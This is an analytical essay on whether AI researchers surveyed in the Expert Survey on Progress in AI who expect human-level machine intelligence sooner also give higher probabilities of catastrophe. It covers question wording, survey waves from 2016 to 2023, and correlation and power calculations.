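# Timelines and catastrophe probability among respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

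## What the survey asks, and what would count as a link

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire about the future of artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sends it to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, mostly conferences, and has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers replied in 2016, 21% of the 1,634 authors the organizers wrote to. The 2022 wave had 738 respondents. In 2023 the organizers recruited from six venues instead of two and offered participants $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports 2,778 respondents to that wave, 15% of the people reached. The organizers told invitees that year only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", to avoid having interest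 in disaster decide who took part.

The survey asks respondents, among other things, when they expect machines to be able to outdo human workers at everything, and how likely they think it is that the result will be a disaster on the scale of human extinction. AI Impacts publishes averages of both answers, but we can't tell from the averages whether the people who think AI is coming soon are also the people who think it is dangerous. For that, we need to know which individuals gave which pairs of answers. The results also depend a good deal on how the researchers word the questions and which questions each respondent gets.

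### The date

AI Impacts defines its milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They should also consider feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI counts as having arrived even if no one has adopted it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also instructs respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

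That assumption of an undisturbed world matters because it applies to the dates but not to some of the risk answers. Someone who expects a world war to wreck the supply of computer chips in the 2030s has to ignore that expectation when giving a date, but can take it into account when later giving a probability of extinction.

AI Impacts collects the date in two ways and assigns each respondent to one of them at random. In the fixed-probabilities framing, people write down how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the last figure is 50 years. The 40 got into an earlier wave by mistake, and Grace and colleagues kept it for consistency.)

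A person's timeline is the number of years until they give HLMI a 50% chance. Only people in the fixed-probabilities framing state it outright, so an analyst has to estimate it for everyone else. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over positive numbers, to each person's three points, and the 50% year can be read off the curve. The choice of curve matters little for someone who answers 20%, 50% and 80%. But for someone who answers 5%, 10% and 25%, the 50% year lies well past the last point, and the estimate depends on the choice of curve as well as on their answers.

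The framing of the question also affects the timelines people give. In 2023 the fixed-years group gave 34 years to a 50% chance of HLMI, compared with 17 for the fixed-probabilities group. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so their opinions of the danger don't explain this gap. Pooling the groups adds a large random shift to the timelines, which tends to hide any link between timelines and catastrophe probability. Looking for the link within each framing avoids this problem but leaves only half the respondents in each analysis.

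Instead of the HLMI question, AI Impacts asks some respondents about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. As defined, this is nearly the same event as HLMI, but the forecasts for it were more than sixty years later in each of the first three waves, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. A date for full automation of labor therefore can't replace a missing HLMI date.

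### The catastrophe

Every respondent gets the long-run impact question, which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reproduces as respondents saw it. The question begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then forecast the overall long-run effect on humanity by splitting 100% among five outcomes: "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The share a respondent gives to "extremely bad" is their catastrophe probability.

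The measure is slightly imprecise. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology that it is not entirely clear which extremely bad outcomes people have in mind, and some respondents mention risks other than extinction in their written comments. The shares must also add up to 100%, so anyone who raises the share for "extremely good" must lower at least one other.

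At the end of the survey, each respondent gets one of three further questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the open version, respondents estimate the probability that "future AI advances" will cause this. In the control version, they estimate the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI systems will cause it. The 100-year version repeats the open one and adds "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts does not tell respondents in any version to assume that HLMI will exist.

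The open and control versions date from 2022 and the 100-year version from 2023. Tracing a link back to 2016 is possible only with the long-run impact question.

### Who has both answers

To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. It selects recipients for each question independently, except that each person keeps the same framing throughout. The people who get a given question are therefore a random sample of all respondents, so the resulting gaps in the data make correlations less precise but don't bias them.

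In 2023 the researchers had usable HLMI answers from 1,714 people. Of the risk questions, 2,704 people answered the one on long-run impact, 1,321 the open extinction question, 661 the control version and 655 the 100-year version. Testing for a link requires people who answered both an HLMI question and a risk question. Nearly all of the 1,714 also answered the long-run impact question. For the extinction questions, we can estimate the overlap because the questions were assigned independently. The open version was answered by 48% of the 2,778 respondents, and 48% of 1,714 is about 815. The same calculation gives a little over 400 people for each of the other two versions. Within a single framing, these numbers are about half as large.

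The way questions were assigned to participants in 2016 is harder to reconstruct. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) confirms that participants also received random subsets of the questions that year, but AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains only part of the randomization logic.

Pooling the three extinction questions would recover the full sample, but it would mix differences in wording with differences in belief, because each question is worded differently and answered by different people. In 2022 the control version had a higher median answer than the open one, although it describes a narrower event and so cannot be more probable. AI Impacts points out that two random groups need not agree, and also suggests that a vivid story may have seemed likelier.

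### How the wording can create a link

Take two invented respondents. Ruth gives HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years and a 98% chance within 100, and she is sure that it will come eventually. Karl gives it a 50% chance within 100 years and an 80% chance of ever coming. About the danger they agree completely. If HLMI arrives, whenever that is, both see a 10% chance that it leads to extinction or something equally bad. To keep the sums simple, suppose they also think that no lesser AI could do this and that the disaster would follow HLMI promptly. Then

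P(catastrophe by some year) = P(HLMI by that year) × P(catastrophe, given HLMI)

and their answers are as follows.

| Question | Ruth (timeline 20 years) | Karl (timeline 100 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact, HLMI assumed | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction, open | 100% × 10% = 10% | 80% × 10% = 8% |
| Extinction within 100 years | 98% × 10% = 9.8% | 50% × 10% = 5% |

With the 100-year limit, Karl's answer is half of Ruth's, which overstates how much their worry differs. He gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving after the deadline, and his answer excludes the risk from such a late arrival. Without a limit, the remaining gap comes only from the 20% chance he gives to HLMI never arriving. When the researchers tell him to assume HLMI arrives, he and Ruth give the same answer.

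Real respondents may not share Ruth and Karl's simplifying assumptions. Some may fear an AI well short of HLMI, such as one that helps a terrorist build a virus. That risk can arise before HLMI, so a late HLMI date lowers their answer by less. But if a disaster would take decades to unfold, the 100-year limit cuts off more of Karl's risk than the table shows, and hardly any more of Ruth's.

Dates can still affect answers to the long-run impact question. Ruth expects HLMI in the 2040s and Karl expects it in the 2120s, and they might both think a later arrival is safer because people will have had longer to prepare. Their answers would then differ because they see different amounts of danger in the HLMI they each expect, which is the difference worth measuring. This makes the long-run impact question the better test, even though the extinction questions are more explicit about what counts as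 a catastrophe.

### People, suppositions and averages

Timelines and catastrophe probabilities are linked if respondents who expect HLMI earlier tend to give higher, or lower, probabilities of catastrophe than those who expect it later. This pattern across respondents is easily confused with what one respondent thinks would happen if HLMI came sooner.

A thread on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, shows the difference. In *Forecasting thread*, elifland (2022) asked readers how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI, a looser concept related to HLMI) arrived in each of five periods. elifland's own estimates were 65% for arrival before 2025, 60% for 2025 to 2030, 55% for the 2030s, 50% for 2040 to 2060 and 45% for anything later. elifland weighted these by the chance of AGI arriving in each period (1%, 8%, 28%, 25%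 and 38%) and got a total of 50.45%. The estimates are lower for later periods mostly because elifland thought extra years would help if humanity has to solve the safety problem through hard technical work. elifland thought the extra years would matter little if the problem is easy, and was unsure whether they would help if success depends on governments and companies coordinating.

Those figures all come from one forecaster and show how that person thinks risk depends on dates. ESPAI respondents don't give such a set of figures for HLMI. Each gives a timeline and one or two probabilities, so we can compare Ruth's answers with Karl's, but we can't compare the risk Ruth expects if HLMI arrives early with the risk she expects if it arrives late.

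If respondents think that the date of AGI affects the risk of catastrophe, this can produce a link between timelines and catastrophe probability across respondents. Suppose they all held elifland's five figures and differed only over dates. Someone certain of AGI between 2025 and 2030 would put the probability of catastrophe at 60%, and someone certain of it after 2060 would put it at 45%. But a link across respondents does not show that they think the date matters. The same link would appear if they all thought it made no difference, but those most impressed by AI tended both to expect it early and to fear it.

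A commenter on the LessWrong copy of elifland's thread ran into a subtler version of the problem. The commenter expected AGI early and had often said that things would probably be fine if two better-known forecasters with later dates were right. Yet the commenter's own probabilities of doom if AGI arrived late were higher than expected. The explanation was that supposing AGI comes late is different from believing what people with late timelines believe. For someone who expects AGI early, the worlds where it comes late are mostly strange ones, such as one in which a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a fifteen-year ban that lasts until North Korea builds AGI anyway. AI would be cheaper to make by then and might advance faster once it arrived, so those worlds look more dangerous than the ordinary late world that a forecaster with later dates has in mind. Even if one person gave a probability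 of doom for every arrival date, then, those answers would not show what that person would say if they held someone else's timeline.

Averages from successive waves are even weaker evidence of a link between respondents' timelines and their catastrophe probabilities. Suppose three people in one wave give timelines of 20, 40 and 60 years and respective catastrophe probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%. In the next wave, three other people give 10, 30 and 50 years and 12%, 6% and 0%. The average timeline falls from 40 years to 30 and the average probability from 10% to 6%, so the averages suggest that earlier dates go with less worry. But within each wave, people with earlier timelines always give higher probabilities. The survey's real averages moved the same way between 2022 and 2023, with an earlier HLMI date and a lower mean probability of an extremely bad outcome. That change is compatible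 with a positive link, a negative link or no link among the respondents.

### Putting a number on it

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For each person, take how far their timeline lies from the average timeline and multiply it by how far their probability lies from the average probability. Add up the products and scale the total so that it must fall between −1 and 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

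x is a timeline in years, y is a catastrophe probability, and the bars mark averages. A value of 1 or −1 means all the points lie on a straight line, and 0 means they show no linear trend.

Suppose five people have timelines of 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 years and give catastrophe probabilities of 30%, 5%, 10%, 5% and 0%, respectively. The averages are 25 years and 10%. The person with the 10-year timeline is 15 years below the average timeline and 20 percentage points above the average probability, which gives a product of −300. The five products sum to −525, and dividing by the denominator of about 742 gives a correlation, r, of −0.71.

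A rank correlation (Spearman's is the standard one) replaces each answer with its place in the order and then applies the same formula. The timelines become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the probabilities become 5, 2.5, 4, 2.5 and 1, where the two people who said 5% share the average of their places. The result is −0.82. Rank correlation detects any consistent upward or downward trend, straight or curved, and ignores the size of the gaps between answers. This matters when a few people give dates very far in the future, because those dates can dominate a Pearson correlation.

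Both results are negative because an earlier date is a smaller number of years, so the coefficient is below zero when earlier dates go with higher risk. With fixed-years answers, one could skip the fitted curve and correlate the stated chance of HLMI within 20 years with the catastrophe probability. The same pattern would then give a positive coefficient, so anyone quoting a coefficient from this survey needs to specify whether higher values of the timeline measure mean earlier or later HLMI.

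Even if timelines and risk are wholly unrelated in the population, a sample will rarely give exactly zero. Statisticians handle this with Fisher's transformation, which turns r into a quantity with a roughly bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people with both answers. Near zero the transformation hardly changes r, so about 95% of samples from an unlinked population should give a coefficient within

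±1.96 / √(n − 3)

of zero. With n = 150 the margin is 0.16. That is about the best one could hope for with the open extinction question in 2022, which 149 people answered, not all of whom had an HLMI timeline. With n = 1,714, the ceiling for 2023, it is 0.05. A coefficient of 0.05 would account for a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's answers, so in a sample of that size a link can pass the test and still be too weak to matter.

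The margin also applies to each coefficient separately. Four risk questions and two framings give eight coefficients. In eight independent tests on data with no link, the chance of at least one result falling outside its margin would be about one in three.

The margin accounts for chance, but not for the effect of wording that Ruth and Karl illustrate. In a hypothetical population, half the people have Ruth's dates and half have Karl's. The danger they see in HLMI averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and is unrelated to their dates. The Pearson correlation between timeline and answer would be zero for the long-run impact question, −0.07 for the open extinction question and −0.20 for the 100-year version. For the 400 or so people who should have both a timeline and a 100-year answer in 2023, the margin is 0.10, so wording alone could produce a correlation twice that size,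 though an even split between 20 and 100 years probably exaggerates the effect.

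## The 2016 and 2022 waves

The published results of the 2016 and 2022 waves present respondents' HLMI dates and catastrophe probabilities separately. No correlation between the two is reported in the paper on the 2016 wave, on AI Impacts' results page for either wave, or in the blog post announcing the 2022 results. The nearest thing to a test is a similar survey that a partly overlapping team ran in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) reports almost no relation in that survey between respondents' dates and how good or bad they expected the overall effect of advanced AI to be. Dates could still be related to the probability of catastrophe, which is a different quantity.

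### The 2016 results

The 2016 forecast, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine, combined two groups of respondents whose answers differed considerably. According to AI Impacts, the median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing were 15, 40 and 100 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In the fixed-years framing, they were a 1% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 40. The median respondent therefore put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 50% in the first framing and 30% in the second.

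On long-run impact, the median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%.

It's unclear how much thought respondents gave these numbers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that a third of respondents had thought "very little" or "a little" about when something like HLMI would arrive. AI Impacts considered the 5% figure notable but added that it might be a "misuse of small probabilities". If many respondents made up a date or a percentage on the spot, any link between their considered views on timelines and catastrophe will look weaker in the data than it is.

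The paper doesn't report how many people answered both questions, but other figures give a rough range. Zhang and colleagues compared 727 impact answers from 2016 and 2019, of which 373 came from 2019. That leaves 354 for 2016, two more than the number of respondents in the original paper, so nearly everyone must have answered the impact question. Most but not all respondents received the HLMI question, so between about 180 and 350 people answered both.

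### Who expected HLMI early in 2016

The 2016 team examined why timelines differ between respondents. They ran a regression on the logarithm of each respondent's timeline, so that an increase from 10 years to 20 counts the same as one from 50 to 100. The regression estimated how timelines shift with each of five factors while holding the others fixed: gender, citation count, years since starting a PhD, question framing, and the region where the respondent studied as an undergraduate.

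Timelines varied most by the region where respondents had studied. Compared with those who had studied in Asia, respondents who had studied in North America gave timelines about 2.9 times as long, and those who had studied in Europe about 1.7 times as long. The fixed-probabilities framing shortened timelines by about 29%. Gender, citations and seniority had no clear effect. In the combined forecasts, the chance of HLMI reached 50% in 30 years for the Asian group and in 74 years for the North American group. The two groups gave similar dates for some nearer events, such as the automation of truck driving, where they differed by less than half a year.

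Catastrophe probability was not among the traits in the regression, but the regional difference in timelines could still affect its correlation with timelines. If everyone educated in Asia said 30 years and 5%, and everyone educated in North America said 74 years and 10%, later timelines would correlate perfectly with higher catastrophe probabilities across the whole sample. Yet within either region, a person's timeline would not help predict their catastrophe probability. The paper does not break the impact answers down by region, so we don't know whether the real data contain a similar pattern. An analyst would want to compute the correlation both for the whole sample and within each region.

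AI Impacts also reports Pearson correlations among answers about an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could speed up its own development once it does most research. Each of these correlations uses only the people who received both questions, as a correlation between timelines and catastrophe probability would. It also reports correlations among answers on how much slower AI progress would have been with less funding, data, computing or research effort.

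There is no coefficient relating respondents' timelines to their catastrophe probabilities, probably just because there were so many things to calculate. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) describes a spreadsheet of 344 columns, more than half of them for boxes that respondents could fill in. That means at least 173 such columns, which make nearly 15,000 possible pairs. The missing coefficient is therefore poor evidence that someone looked for a link and found nothing.

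### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues wrote to new researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and also to the 2016 respondents. They asked the new group about a different milestone, human-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060, compared with 2058 when the team reanalyzed the 2016 answers with the same method. The forecast was later even though the new milestone should come sooner than ESPAI's HLMI, which covers every task.

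The impact question kept its wording, except for the definition of the milestone. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2% and the mean was 7%, both lower than in 2016. Of the 373 people who answered, 11% put all their probability on the two good outcomes.

The recontacted respondents allow a rough check of whether the easier milestone made people less worried, because they saw the 2016 definition. Zhang and colleagues calculated each person's expected impact by scoring the five outcomes from 2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad) and weighting the scores by that person's probabilities. The average was 0.15 points lower under the 2016 definition, with a standard error of 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. Among the 68 people who answered the impact question in both years, average expected impact hardly changed. These results don't rule out an effect of the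 definition, but they aren't strong evidence for one.

The team also used expected impact in its comparison with dates. Their fullest regression, with 289 people, predicts the logarithm of the timeline from demographic traits, publication record, workplace, familiarity with AI safety, question framing and expected impact. The coefficient on expected impact is −0.028, with a standard error of 0.123. If this is the effect per point on the scale, someone who expects HLMI to be "on balance good" gives a timeline about 3% shorter than an otherwise similar person who expects it to be "more or less neutral", with a 95% interval from 24% shorter to 24% longer.

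A regression coefficient is hard to compare with a correlation as it stands, but the coefficient and its standard error are enough to estimate a partial correlation, meaning the correlation left over once the other predictors are held fixed:

r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the coefficient divided by its standard error, or −0.23, and df is the number of people minus the number of coefficients in the regression, or 272. This gives a partial correlation of about −0.01, with a margin of 0.12 either way. The conversion is approximate, and Zhang and colleagues do not make it. But it suggests that, in 2019 at least, when people expected human-level AI was not strongly related to how well they expected it to turn out, after controlling for their other traits.

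By comparison, the framing of the question had a large effect. Its coefficient of −0.570 means that people asked for years gave timelines about 43% shorter than people asked for probabilities. The paper's figure of 57% comes from reading the logarithmic coefficient directly as a percentage. The team asks anyone citing these regressions to mention that none of the significant results would remain significant after a correction for the number of predictors tested.

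### Why expected impact can miss a link to catastrophe

Consider two more invented respondents. Mei expects HLMI in 15 years and Tom expects it in 60. They answer the impact question as follows.

| Outcome (value) | Mei (15 years) | Tom (60 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (2) | 40% | 10% |
| On balance good (1) | 20% | 40% |
| More or less neutral (0) | 10% | 40% |
| On balance bad (−1) | 10% | 10% |
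| Extremely bad (−2) | 20% | 0% |
| Expected impact | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Mei and Tom expect the same impact on average because Mei's extra hope cancels out her extra fear. In a sample of people like these two, dates would be perfectly correlated with the probability of catastrophe but unrelated to expected impact. Real answers won't be this neat, but the pattern is plausible, since someone who is very impressed by AI may well expect it early and also think its effects will be extreme, whether good or bad. The 2019 regression would not detect this link between dates and the probability of catastrophe.

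The choice of predictors could also hide part of the link between early dates and high probabilities of catastrophe. If people who have read a lot about AI safety tend to give both, the regression removes that part of the link, because it holds familiarity with AI safety fixed. This is sensible for finding out what drives people's dates, but less helpful for finding out whether the people who give early dates are also the worried ones.

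A more basic problem affects the ESPAI waves too. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's date for human-level AI and the same person's dates for narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel (p = 0.70 in one model and 0.79 in another). This is surprising, because you would expect someone who thinks AI is moving fast to give earlier dates for most things. Perhaps human-level AI depends on considerations that have little to do with the narrower milestones, or perhaps the dates are mostly noise.

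If they are mostly noise, any correlation with catastrophe probability shrinks too. The standard formula is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of dates × reliability of probabilities)

where reliability is the share of the variation in an answer that reflects real differences between people. If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of −0.30 would show up as −0.15. No one knows the real reliabilities, but people who answered twice could help to estimate them. The 2019 survey had HLMI dates from 49 people who had also given dates in 2016. If those with early dates in 2016 were still the ones with early dates in 2019, the dates would be fairly reliable, although three years is also long enough for people to really change their minds.

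### The 2022 results

In 2022 AI Impacts went back to its original definition of HLMI. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports 29 years for respondents asked to give a number of years and 46 for those asked to give probabilities, so the framing again made a large difference.

The long-run impact question had 559 answers. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, as in 2016, but the mean had risen to 14%. 48% of respondents gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave 0%. Only about a quarter gave a probability between 0% and 10%, near the median that most reports of the survey quote.

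| Long-run impact | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, median | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| On balance good, median | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| More or less neutral, median | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| On balance bad, median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad, median | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Extremely bad, mean | 9% | 7% | 14% |

Two extinction questions were new in 2022. The open version had a median of 5%, and the control version, with 162 answers, had a median of 10%. The narrower question may have received the higher figure because of noise, because people judge vivid scenarios to be more likely, or because answers cluster on round numbers. Grace points out that the middle of the distribution falls close to the divide between people who say 5% and those who say 10%, and with answers clustered this way, a few respondents can move the median from one to the other.

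Grace added these questions because "extremely bad" seemed ambiguous in retrospect. She takes the similar medians as a sign that respondents had not been using the phrase for merely disastrous outcomes. This gives some support for using the impact question as a measure of catastrophe, but comparing each person's answers on extinction and "extremely bad" would be a better check than comparing medians.

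The published figures give almost no evidence about whether the worried respondents were the ones with early dates. Of the 559 respondents, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the respondents were split by timeline into an earlier and a later half, that figure could come from 48% of each half, or from 96% of either half and nobody in the other. All three possibilities are compatible with every average AI Impacts reports, and the distribution of dates doesn't help to choose between them.

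Comparing 2022 with 2016 doesn't establish a consistent relationship between timelines and catastrophe probability. The timeline shortened by eight years and the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome rose by five percentage points, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell as the timeline shortened again.

The raw answers could settle the matter. Grace posted an anonymized version of the 2022 data and encouraged readers to analyze it and share their results. The calculation isn't difficult. It involves choosing a number to stand for "never", then computing a rank correlation within each framing for the respondents who gave both an HLMI forecast and a probability of an extremely bad outcome.

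The 2022 wave could also be used to test whether people whose forecasts moved earlier became more worried about catastrophe. AI Impacts invited everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey to take part again, and gave them the questions they had answered before. Fixed traits, such as where someone went to university, couldn't explain a link between changes in the same person's answers. However, the small number of repeat respondents limits this test. The 2019 survey could match only 49 people's HLMI forecasts, and with 49 pairs the margin of error for a correlation is 0.29.

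### What the samples could detect

For each question, the table gives the 95% margin around zero, which shows how small a link someone could find if they calculated these coefficients. Each margin is based on the largest number of pairs the sample could contain.

| Wave and question | Most pairs possible | Margin | True correlation detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, long-run impact | 352 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
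| 2022, long-run impact | 559 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2022, extinction (open) | 149 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 2022, extinction (control) | 162 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The last column is there because the margin somewhat understates how strong a correlation must be to be detected reliably. If the true correlation is exactly 0.08, about half of all samples of 559 will give a coefficient below 0.08, and the link will go undetected in those. An 80% chance of detecting a link requires a true correlation about 1.4 times the margin.

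In the 2022 sample, a correlation of 0.08 between being in the earlier half and giving at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome would mean that about 52% of the earlier half and 44% of the later half gave such a chance. At 0.16, the margin for the open extinction question, the shares would be about 56% and 40%. A sample of 559 could therefore miss only a fairly small difference, but a sample of 149 could miss one that most people would find interesting.

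The true margins are wider than those in the table because not everyone who answered a risk question also gave an HLMI date. In 2023, about 62% of respondents gave a usable date. If the share was the same in 2022, there would be about 345 pairs for long-run impact and 92 for the open extinction question, with margins of 0.11 and 0.21. Looking at one framing at a time halves the number of pairs, which leaves fewer than 50 people in each group for the open extinction question. Only a quite strong link would show up in groups that small.

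Combining the waves would recover some precision for the long-run impact question. An analyst could calculate a coefficient for each wave and then average the two, giving more weight to the larger sample. With every possible pair included, the margin would be about 0.07. Calculating a single coefficient from the pooled answers would be a mistake, because the 2022 respondents gave shorter timelines and a higher mean probability of catastrophe than the 2016 respondents. That difference would create a negative correlation in the pooled sample even if neither wave had one.

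## The 2023 wave and the explanations for a link

The 2023 wave offers the best chance of finding a link between timelines and catastrophe probability because it is nearly four times the size of any earlier wave, but its published results contain no coefficient either. Grace and colleagues break their results down by region, seniority and several other traits, but they don't compare the risk answers of early and late forecasters. The results page from AI Impacts doesn't make this comparison, and there seems to be no published reanalysis of the open data that does. So we don't know which group gave higher catastrophe probabilities in 2023, or by how much.

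The published results show how worried respondents were overall. They also contain some evidence about why a person might both expect HLMI early and fear it, and about traits that could make the two beliefs look connected when they aren't.

### How worried respondents were

The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which was 24 years away. On the long-run impact question, the mean probabilities were 23% for "extremely good", 29% for "on balance good", 21% for "more or less neutral", 18% for "on balance bad" and 9% for "extremely bad". The table compares the "extremely bad" answers with the answers to the three extinction questions.

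| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact, extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction, open | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction, control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction, 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That share was 58% across all respondents, which implies about 78% among those who did not think good outcomes more likely.

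The mean for "extremely bad" is much lower than the mean for the open extinction question, which is odd because extinction is the survey's own example of an extremely bad outcome. Also, only the impact question has respondents assume that HLMI will exist, which should if anything raise their answers. Perhaps people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes put something on each, which leaves less for the worst. High answers are rarer on the impact question. According to the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues, one in ten respondents gave at least 25% to "extremely bad". On the open extinction question, the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents answered 19% or more.

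The respondents who seem worried from their answers to the impact question may not be the same ones who seem worried from their answers to an extinction question. Nearly everyone answered the impact question and one of the extinction questions, so analysts could use the open data to check how closely the answers agree. If they agree poorly, the link between timelines and catastrophe probability could depend a lot on which question an analyst uses.

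The larger sample also helps show whether the question's wording affects answers. In 2022 the control version of the extinction question had a higher median than the open version, possibly by chance. In 2023 its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 2.3, so chance is no longer a good explanation. The 100-year version's mean was 1.8 points below the open version's, within the margin of 2.1, but the share of people who gave at least 10% was 6 points lower, just outside its margin of 5. The deadline probably lowers some people's answers, as it lowered Karl's, but the average effect seems modest.

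### How small a link the sample could reveal

Among respondents with usable HLMI forecasts, 875 had the fixed-probabilities framing and 837 the fixed-years framing. Within either framing, the correlation between these forecasts and answers about long-run impact would therefore have a margin of error of about 0.07 around zero. Averaging the two correlations would reduce the margin to about 0.05, which would be enough to detect a true correlation of 0.07 about four times in five.

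If we split respondents into earlier and later halves by timeline, as for 2022, a correlation of 0.07 would mean that about 41% of the earlier half and 35% of the later half gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The 2023 data could therefore be enough to detect quite a small difference, and finding no correlation in them would be fairly good evidence that any link is weak. The open extinction question is less sensitive. About 815 people should have both answers, which gives a margin of 0.07 after averaging the framings.

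These figures only cover sampling error, and careless answers could still hide a stronger link.

### Less time to prepare

If many respondents think an early HLMI is more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare, those who expect HLMI sooner should assign more probability to the "extremely bad" outcome and less to the better outcomes.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 675 respondents what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. The survey did not ask directly whether extra time would make HLMI safer, but if most respondents thought it would greatly reduce the danger, it would be surprising for so many to choose faster progress.

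This evidence is suggestive at best. People who think slower progress is safer may still prefer faster progress because they expect it to cure diseases or make people richer. Some may also doubt that five slow years would change much. Still, the answers make it unlikely that worry about having too little time is common and strong enough to produce a large link by itself.

The same question allows a more direct test of whether lack of time explains the link. If it does, earlier dates should go with higher risk mainly among people who prefer slower progress. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, about 416 of the 675 should also have an HLMI timeline, and about 144 of those would prefer slower progress. The correlations in that group and among the others would have to differ by about 0.20 before we could rule out chance, so the test would detect only a large difference.

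Some respondents also read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI may pursue the goal it has been given in ways nobody wanted. Of these respondents, 57% thought the problem harder than other problems in AI, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today, and 30% thought it less valuable. Many respondents who consider the problem hard therefore don't seem to consider it urgent. If preparation time is what matters, the people who see it as urgent should be mostly those who expect HLMI soon. About 815 people probably answered the questions on both value and HLMI timing, so the data could reveal even a weak relation.

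It's also worth asking how large a link this explanation could produce. elifland's estimates fall by a quarter, from 60% to 45%, between arrival in the late 2020s and arrival after 2060. Suppose ESPAI respondents with later timelines gave, on average, three quarters of the probability that respondents with earlier timelines gave. To match the mean of 16.2% on the open extinction question, the earlier half would have to average about 18.5% and the later half about 13.9%. For a roughly bell-shaped spread of timelines, the difference between the halves converts to a correlation as follows:

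r ≈ difference between halves / (1.6 × standard deviation of the answers)

The standard deviation of the answers is 23 points, so the correlation would be about -0.13 with timelines measured in years. This probably overstates the link, since many people on either side of the midpoint would have similar dates. So even if respondents generally thought that time matters as much as elifland did, their timelines would explain less than 2% of the variation in their answers, because they would disagree so much about the danger for other reasons.

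### A belief that AI will be powerful

People who are very impressed by AI may, like Mei, expect HLMI early and give high probabilities to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes, whereas people worried that there is too little time to prepare should not give a high probability to "extremely good". The "extremely good" answers can therefore help distinguish between these two explanations.

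Three invented respondents show the difference.

| | Ana (15 years) | Ben (60 years) | Lena (15 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Extremely bad | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Either extreme | 45% | 15% | 15% |
| Share of the extremes that is bad | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Ana and Lena both expect HLMI early and both are more worried than Ben. Ana thinks an extreme outcome is three times as likely as Ben does, but she agrees with him that two thirds of that probability should go to the good extreme. Lena agrees with Ben about how likely an extreme outcome is, but she is much more pessimistic about which extreme it would be. An analyst could separate these two kinds of worry by splitting each person's catastrophe probability into two factors:

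P(extremely bad) = P(either extreme) × P(extremely bad, given either extreme)

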